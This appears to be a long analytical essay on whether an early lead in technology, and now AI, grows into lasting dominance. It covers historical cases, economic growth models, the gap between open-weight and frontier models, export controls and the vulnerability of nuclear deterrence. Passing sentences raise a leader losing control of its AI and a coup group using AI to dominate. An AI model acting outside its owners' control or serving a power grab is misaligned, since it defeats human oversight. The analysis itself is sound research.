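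Hoffman said in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder was important for conquest because it let a small number of people exercise a lot of influence. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 167 men defeated an Inca imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Their greatest advantage came from their swords, lances and horses rather than their guns, but Hoffman counts all three as part of "gunpowder technology", along with training, tactics and supply. This definition is so broad that almost anything that helped Europeans win supports his thesis.

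Some historians give more credit to local allies. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital, about 75,000 Native Americans fought or worked alongside his 904 Europeans. Hoffman replies that these allies joined Cortés because they could not beat the Aztecs without his technology. This is a good reply, but Cortés also needed the allies to win, and the same weapons might have achieved very little if the Aztecs had had fewer enemies.

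The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Power over Peoples*, argues that superior technology works only in particular environments and that the people under attack may respond in unexpected ways. In West Africa, for example, some 97% of British troops died or had to leave the army between 1823 and 1836. By 1909–13, medicine had reduced the death rate to under 1%, and Europeans could take advantage of their better guns. In 1893, 700 Europeans with machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors armed with rifles. But the Zulus had beaten the British at Isandlwana in 1879, and Britain eventually gave up trying to conquer Afghanistan.

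Hoffman and Headrick disagree about how long the European lead lasted. Hoffman starts with the Portuguese, whose armed ships preyed on Asian trade from about 1500. Headrick describes a three-century stalemate in Asian waters. A reviewer in Connections, a history journal, found several factual errors in Headrick's book but agrees with him that European supremacy was late and brief. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as supremacy, since a few ships could extort money from merchants long before any European army could rule the interior of Asia or Africa.

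No European country kept the best weapons to itself. The French firm Schneider introduced steel armour for warships in 1876 and added nickel in 1889, but by 1893 the German firm Krupp had a better process, which soon became standard throughout western Europe. The European powers pulled ahead of the rest of the world, but none got far ahead of the others. Their citizens did not necessarily gain much either. Hoffman cites evidence that between 1880 and 1912 the British Empire made no profit and redistributed income from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes.

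### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise and led the world in manufacturing for roughly a century, but by the 1890s the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain did. Britain became very rich and acquired a huge empire, but it could not dictate to the other great powers of Europe, which industrialised too.

The British government tried to stop skilled workers from leaving for France and to lure back those who had already left, but it largely failed. British companies were also willing to sell what they knew. Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth exported weapons technology to Japan, Italy and Russia.

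Military and industrial power may have reinforced each other. The economic historian Robert Allen and others argue that victories at sea won Britain a large share of intercontinental trade, which raised British wages and gave inventors a reason to replace workers with machines. Using Allen's model, Hoffman calculates that if France had won the same trade instead, French wages in 1800 would have been only 2% higher, since France had nearly three times as many people to share the gains. But he doubts that high wages drove the process, because they should have drawn French workers to England. Most of the movement was in the other direction, and many of the migrants were mechanics. Hoffman puts more weight on the mechanics' skills and on Britain's political institutions.

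Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives skills a similar role in a more general theory. Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the economy and take decades to spread. People often assume instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up. In his account, the country with the most people able to use a general-purpose technology gains most from it, even if somebody else invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled at chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through more of its industries.

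The United States also had abundant natural resources and an enormous domestic market, so it is hard to know how much of its success came from its engineers. There have also been only a few industrial revolutions to compare. But Ding's theory explains how Britain could lose its lead without losing its ability to invent.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States, with help from British and refugee scientists, tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. Soviet spies stole the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952. The American monopoly lasted only four years, though the United States had many more bombs than the Soviet Union for years afterwards.

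The United States had few atomic bombs in the late 1940s. It had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, according to figures the government later declassified. Technicians needed days to assemble them, and few aircraft could carry them. In 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

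Politics also restrained American leaders. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, said that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike. They also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They even proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan.

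The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and from June Stalin blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. President Truman moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air rather than attacking.

Some people did urge him or his officials to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. In 1950, after the Soviet test, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war to compel peace, and the Air Force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, for saying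 that he was ready to bomb Soviet atomic sites. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that leaders restrain themselves, because the decision not to attack had too many possible causes. With 13 bombs and an army that was going home, even a ruthless president might have decided against a war. American leaders were also willing to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, as they had shown in 1945 against a country that had attacked them, but they refused to start a new war. We would learn more about their morals if they had believed that conquest would be quick and safe. Europeans in Africa often did believe this, and they conquered most of the continent. The United States itself had used superior weapons to take land from Native Americans and to force Japan to trade. Attitudes to conquest may have changed by 1945, but the wider record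 of democracies in war is better evidence for that than a single monopoly.

### Cheap drones

Israel and the United States developed the first widely used military drones. Israel flew them over Lebanon in 1982, and in 2001 the United States began firing missiles from its Predator. For some years only a few countries had anything similar. Turkey then built a cheaper armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2. In 2020 Azerbaijan used it, along with Israeli drones, to destroy many Armenian tanks and air defences and retake territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. But Azerbaijan was much richer and more populous than Armenia, so it might have won without the drones.

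Ukraine is harder to interpret. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers turned small commercial drones, often made from Chinese parts, into scouts and guided bombs. These made up for some of Ukraine's shortage of artillery, and sea drones helped it drive Russian warships from the western Black Sea even though it had almost no navy. Russia soon copied the small drones. It also bought larger ones from Iran, then learned to make them. A new type of drone might work well for a few months until the enemy jammed its radio signals. Russia then widely used drones guided through a long optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, and Ukraine did the same.

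The countries that pioneered military drones lost any monopoly on them within about two decades, and the lead gained from a particular improvement could disappear in a season. Drones helped the weaker side survive, but the stronger side could also build them in large numbers.

### Adopting a weapon and using it well

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz predicts who will adopt a new way of fighting from how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation, so rich states can follow the inventor. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require extensive reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but its navy saw aircraft mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies made carriers their main striking force and were ahead of Britain by the Second World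 War.

On this theory, the leading military power can be badly placed to benefit from an invention, because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting. Small drones are cheap, so the main obstacle to using them is probably an army's organisation. A Ukrainian unit that can buy a drone one week and ask its designer for changes the next has an advantage over an army that takes years to approve a purchase.

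Buying the weapon and reorganising around it may still not be enough. Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), argues that since the First World War success in land battles has depended largely on what he calls the modern system, in which soldiers spread out, hide, move in small groups and pin the enemy down with fire while others advance. Better weapons kill many more of the soldiers who do this badly but make less difference to those who do it well. Biddle accepts that advanced weapons helped the United States and its allies defeat Iraq so easily in 1991, but he thinks the result would have been less one-sided without Iraqi mistakes such as poorly prepared positions.

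Biddle treats skill and technology as separate causes, whereas Hoffman's definition of technology includes tactics and training, so they may agree about what won a battle but disagree about whether to call it technology. The war in Ukraine fits Biddle's theory in that soldiers survive by dispersing and hiding, and quick breakthroughs have been rare. If drones made hiding impossible, skill would protect soldiers much less and having the best machines would matter more.

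### Wars between strong and weak sides

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, used a large set of past wars to ask how often much stronger sides win. Arreguin-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, drawn mostly from a standard database of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's score, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if the ratio is still at least 5 to 1. Strong sides won 71.5% of these wars, but less often as time went on:

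| Period | Number of wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

He attributes the trend to strategy. An army can attack directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's forces, or indirectly, by trying to break the enemy's will, as guerrillas do. In the 2001 article, strong sides won 76% of wars when both sides used the same approach and 37% when they used opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer on average, 4.9 years against 2.7, which gives the public or the elite of a strong country time to tire of the war. These wars became more common too, rising from 6% of the total in the first period to 22% in the last. This rise can explain at most part of the trend. Even if every additional mismatch had turned a victory into a defeat,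 the strong side's success rate would have fallen by only 16 points, and it fell by 39.

Arreguín-Toft's coding has several problems. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. This is defensible if the strong side failed to get what it wanted, but it does not mean the weak side won. The totals are small enough for this to matter. Strong sides won 21 of the 43 wars after 1950, so if 11 of their 22 losses were really stalemates or unfinished wars, leaving these out would raise their success rate to 66%, about what it was in the previous period. He also assigns a single type to wars that had several phases. For example, he codes the South African War of 1899–1902 by its final phase. But armies often change strategy because they are losing, so a war's final strategies may be a result of how it was going as well as a cause of how it ended.

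The measure of power is a more serious problem here, because it leaves out technology and wealth. In 1839 China had far more people and soldiers than Britain, which was about to defeat it in the First Opium War. Multiplying population by number of soldiers also exaggerates differences. A country with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its opponent scores about ten times as high, which is enough for inclusion. The data are therefore good evidence that large countries often fail to subdue small ones, but only indirect evidence about countries with better technology. The American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, which Winter-Levy mentions, are more relevant, because the United States had far better technology than its opponents in both wars.

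### How AI compares

AI resembles the technologies that Ding writes about because it is useful for almost everything. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, examines whether AI could separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did, and compares countries by investment, performance and adoption. If Ding is right, adoption deserves the most attention. Like small drones, AI is also easy to copy, at least when its developer publishes the model. The atomic bomb was much harder to copy because it required uranium or plutonium, which even the Soviet Union took years to produce after stealing a design.

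Winter-Levy expects states to take much longer to absorb advanced AI than developers take to invent it, because states have to test it and change their plans and bureaucracies. But he also says a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how a country analyses the intelligence it already collects. The rival couldn't easily copy or counter an advantage it didn't know about, whereas European rulers could see each other's new warships and build their own.

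The largest difference from earlier technologies is that AI might do the work that slowed their inventors down. Armed forces had to reorganise (Horowitz), soldiers needed years of training (Biddle), and economies needed engineers (Ding). An AI good enough to plan the reorganisation, operate the weapons and do the engineering could remove much of the delay, and whoever had it first might benefit far more than Britain did from the aircraft carrier. It could also weaken the main defence of guerrillas, which is to outlast an enemy whose public is tired of casualties. Current AI cannot do all of this. As long as AI still needs capable people and willing institutions, the older cases are a reasonable guide. In most of them, the inventor had to share the gains or lost them to somebody who used the invention better.

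## Would an early lead in AI grow or fade?

Most earlier inventors lost their lead because others copied them or used the invention better. A lead in AI might last longer if it helped the leader grow faster, because followers would fall further behind even while they improved. Two economic models of how this could happen both produce enormous gaps under some assumptions and none under others. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly followers copy the leader and whether AI speeds up its own development.

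### Growth that speeds up

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody. Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI and robots. He describes this kind of growth with an equation:

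Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a positive constant. The equation implies that a country's growth rate equals k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2, and the follower starts with 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
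|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 : 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 : 1 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 : 1 | 100% | 2.0% |

The leader's share of their combined output rises from 67% to 98%, although the follower never shrinks. Most of the leader's growth comes in the last nine years, when its output rises from 10 to 100. In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth up to some limit on technology or resources. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to become nearly the whole world economy. He considers doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at its first step.

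### Trade, supply chains and precedent

The equation assumes each country grows alone, but countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States, which now produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading, the rest of the world could keep trading and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

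He thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. (The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73%.) Britain is a weak precedent, however, because its share started small and never came close to half. A bloc could more plausibly succeed, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

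No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss from ending trade. Suppose it produces 60% of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. It would still produce 60% of the total, and if output doubled every year or faster, it would soon return to its earlier level. The leader might also win trade terms that keep it ahead by threatening to stop trading, or it could reduce its trade gradually.

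This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output while everyone else lost one-third, the leader's share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the others would be on course to outgrow it. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories, so unequal damage is quite plausible.

Potential members of a winning bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc formed. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The answer about governments is convincing, but allies are less dependable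 because they may have less in common once their shared rival no longer matters.

### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

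The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If several American companies compete for the work, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Even if one American company takes most of it, the robots are in Germany and can build the next generation of robots there. The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of revenue, and perhaps their customers, to Chinese competitors.

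Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, because it would make everyone poorer, including Americans, but he thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might try. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In that case a large group of countries would share the gains, and none of them would dominate the world alone.

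A temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to take something that others could not copy, such as resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output might claim most of the solar system's resources and keep them after its technology had spread. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could claim more than its share of world output. Other countries would have a strong reason to prevent that.

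Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and thinks it unlikely but not absurd. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else. The rest of the world's factories, machines and other productive assets are worth roughly $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. He later judged faster growth more plausible if AI had first greatly improved its own software.

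### When a head start feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary head start becomes a lasting lead. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals cannot catch up. It can start small, and it does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

Sytsma compares a leading bloc with a following one and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. He measures these gaps in logarithms, so zero means equality and each additional 0.69 doubles the ratio. Once the head start is over and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change like this:

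yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

The two λ terms describe what each gap would do by itself. A negative value means that it shrinks as followers copy the leader. If λx is −0.14, for instance, the technology gap halves every five years. The strength of learning from use is β, since a developer whose AI does more work gets more data for improving it. The extent to which better AI leads to wider use is ρ. When both gaps would shrink by themselves, the lead nevertheless grows if:

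βρ > λxλz

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink quickly on their own (λx and λz are −0.2), but β and ρ are 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04. A lead can therefore grow even if followers copy quickly and AI does not improve itself. In another example, both λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Here βρ is 0.005 and λxλz is 0.0625, so the two blocs return to equality.

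An early lead can grow even when scarce hardware stops the leader from using its AI everywhere. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more, while the follower faces the same shortage with less money.

A positive λx means that better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster. This is the self-reinforcing progress behind Bostrom's crossover point. In Sytsma's model, any positive value eventually makes the lead grow.

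### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values picked at random from wide ranges. Each simulation covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap eventually closed in only 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the head start's length and how quickly investment responded to productivity. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

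| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap is extreme. To open one in 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. So some "decisive" advantages in this model would be hard to notice within a generation.

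These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx.

About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 did. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a one in five chance, but accepted everything else in the model, would therefore put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, instead of the 51% across all the simulations.

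The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma begins with estimates by Daniel Eth and Davidson that software progress doubles the effective computing power behind AI every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. He takes a fourfold speed-up, then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down. But 0.53 is how much the gap would widen in a year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. When the gap is larger, the simulated lead grows much faster than the estimates imply.

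Sytsma also assumes that AI can do any human job, though he shows that a lead can still grow if AI is an imperfect substitute for people. He assumes too that AI's owners stay in control of it. His model leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs, so it excludes cases like Davidson's German factory and may well understate how much a leader's progress helps its rivals.

### Intervening late

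Sytsma next examined what the follower could achieve if it acted only once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its building of infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied these policies to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and counted how many no longer reached it.

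| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 3% avoided | 30% avoided |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6% avoided | 68% avoided |
| Strong full-stack denial | 12% avoided | 93% avoided |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 1% avoided | 19% avoided |

With self-reinforcing progress, even strong denial usually failed, and it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. Acting earlier raised the success rate of denial to about 25%. Without self-reinforcing progress, the follower had more time, and a determined effort usually worked. The figures in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

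A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not restrict the leader's supply of chips unless it or its allies controlled something essential, such as the factories that make them. A follower would have a better chance if it acted sooner, but it would then know less about whether the lead would last.

### How far behind are the followers?

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag also gives some idea of how far China is behind the United States in AI.

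Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of what models can do. In May 2026 it calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had previously estimated three months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure is only approximate.

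AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data. In cyber operations, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. It also reports a lag of about 7 months in a test of how well models understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

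Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later overtook it, but was also well behind the leading American models in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Companies may also have better models that they have not released, which no public test includes.

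Followers can also have cheaper models. AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For work that does not need the best model, a country a few months behind might get much more for its money.

But even a short lag can mean a large difference in power. If the amount of useful work that AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as that of a follower six months behind. If it doubles every month, the same lag means the leader's AI can do 64 times as much. A stable lag should therefore reassure followers only while progress is fairly slow.

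### Copying, theft and export controls

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. In their example, AI progresses through a series of levels, and a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can also use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a better one.

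A follower could also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and stopping a determined effort by a major state requires level five. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think companies are very unlikely to close this gap with a few months of quick fixes. They accept that AI might improve security and that better algorithms could avoid the diminishing returns. But very rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

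Copying might not transfer every skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyber operations. This would make sense if followers can copy only what a model will do for its customers, since American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese developers have still trained good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot achieved a similar result with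 much less computation.

Chips may matter more once a model exists, because a country needs them to run millions of copies. China could therefore be only months behind in the quality of its models but much further behind in how much work they do. In Sytsma's terms, the technology gap would be small and the hardware gap large. Export controls would then limit how much advanced AI China could use more than they would stop China from having it. They also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which could eventually weaken the controls.

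### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even excellent AI will change economies slowly. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, and the long process in which people and organisations learn to use it. They expect this last stage to take decades where mistakes are dangerous, because a model that does well on a test may still be too unreliable for real work.

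If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better AI does not quickly lead to much wider use (ρ in Sytsma's model is small), so the loop between use and improvement is weak and followers have time to copy. Davidson's explosive growth would also have to wait until machines had replaced people in most physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would, or should, shorten these delays by quickly handing AI control of companies and factories. Armed forces may be less willing to wait than hospitals or banks, as the American military's rapid adoption of Maven suggests.

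Slow adoption of AI helps a follower only if the leader also adopts it slowly. A robot that costs $50,000 a year is worth using where it replaces a worker paid $65,000, but not where the worker earns $2,000. Richer countries also tend to have more reliable electricity and more capital. Poor countries might therefore adopt AI years after rich ones, and each year of delay would widen the gap by more as the rich countries' growth accelerated. The United States and China could remain close to each other while both pulled away from most of the world.

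### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research involves a lot of programming, and AI has become much better at it. According to AISI, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by the end of 2025. But research also involves choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run, so faster programming may not make research much faster overall.

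People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and could use AI only on a randomly selected set of those tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date. A later METR experiment, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, though METR thought the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Neither experiment measured AI research.

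AI models may also have begun to improve slightly faster. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, or about 10 points a year. It then rose 12 points in one year, reaching 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro by April 2026. However, the uncertainty range for each of these scores is at least 10 points wide. Companies also spent much more on computing over this period, which could explain faster progress even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

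For a lead to reinforce itself, AI must also help the leader's research more than the follower's. If Chinese researchers can use models almost as good as those in American laboratories, both countries' research may speed up while the gap between them hardly changes. A growing lag would therefore be better evidence of a self-reinforcing lead than fast progress alone. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose by a month, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show that the leaders are pulling away, but the first signs might well appear in models that the leading companies have not yet released.

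## Could the leader defeat a rival that has nuclear weapons?

A country with nuclear weapons may not need to keep up in AI to stay independent. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but have had little success in coercing it on matters it cares about. The political scientist James Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a nuclear state is hard to coerce because it can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. It therefore remains dangerous even while it is losing on the battlefield. However good its AI and robots were, the leader could safely conquer such a state only if it could stop the nuclear weapons from reaching their targets.

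### What a disarming attack requires

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Most of the larger nuclear powers protect it by keeping several kinds of weapon. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to take this capability away. An attacker could destroy all the weapons before anyone launches them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Cutting the links might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell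 the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. The attacker therefore has to destroy or intercept the weapons themselves, and every kind at once, because the rival can use any that it misses.

Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon could be no more than about 1 in 5,800.

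Missile defence helps because it gives the attacker a second chance to stop each weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon before launch | Chance of shooting down each survivor | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

Two fairly good systems together can perform as well as one excellent system. But even in the third row, the attacker has a one in four chance of losing at least one city.

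In practice, failures would not be independent. Suppose the 300 weapons are on six submarines, 50 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. Three weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises to 94%. In the other 6% of cases, at least 50 survive. If the whole attack depended on a single program that had a 99% chance of working perfectly and otherwise failed completely, the attacker would have a 1% chance of facing all 300 weapons.

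For the same average number of surviving weapons, correlated failures thus make a perfect attack more likely, but they also make a failed attack much worse. Missile defence is also least useful when many weapons survive, because it may run out of interceptors. Lalwani said that American defences would probably work against a single long-range missile, but their success rate would fall dramatically against a large number.

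### What it costs to cancel a weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises his claim that such an AI would use sensors to find the rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. That would require paying for an enormous amount of hardware.

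Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how AI might make the hardware affordable. He argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming attack is too expensive, although no law of physics rules it out. His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = leader's cost of cancelling one more weapon ÷ rival's cost of adding it

If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10. The rival can then defeat any missile defence by building more missiles, at a tenth of the leader's expense. If AI cuts the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, whose AI is worse, still pays $1 million per missile, the ratio falls to 0.1. The rival can then no longer restore its deterrent just by building more missiles.

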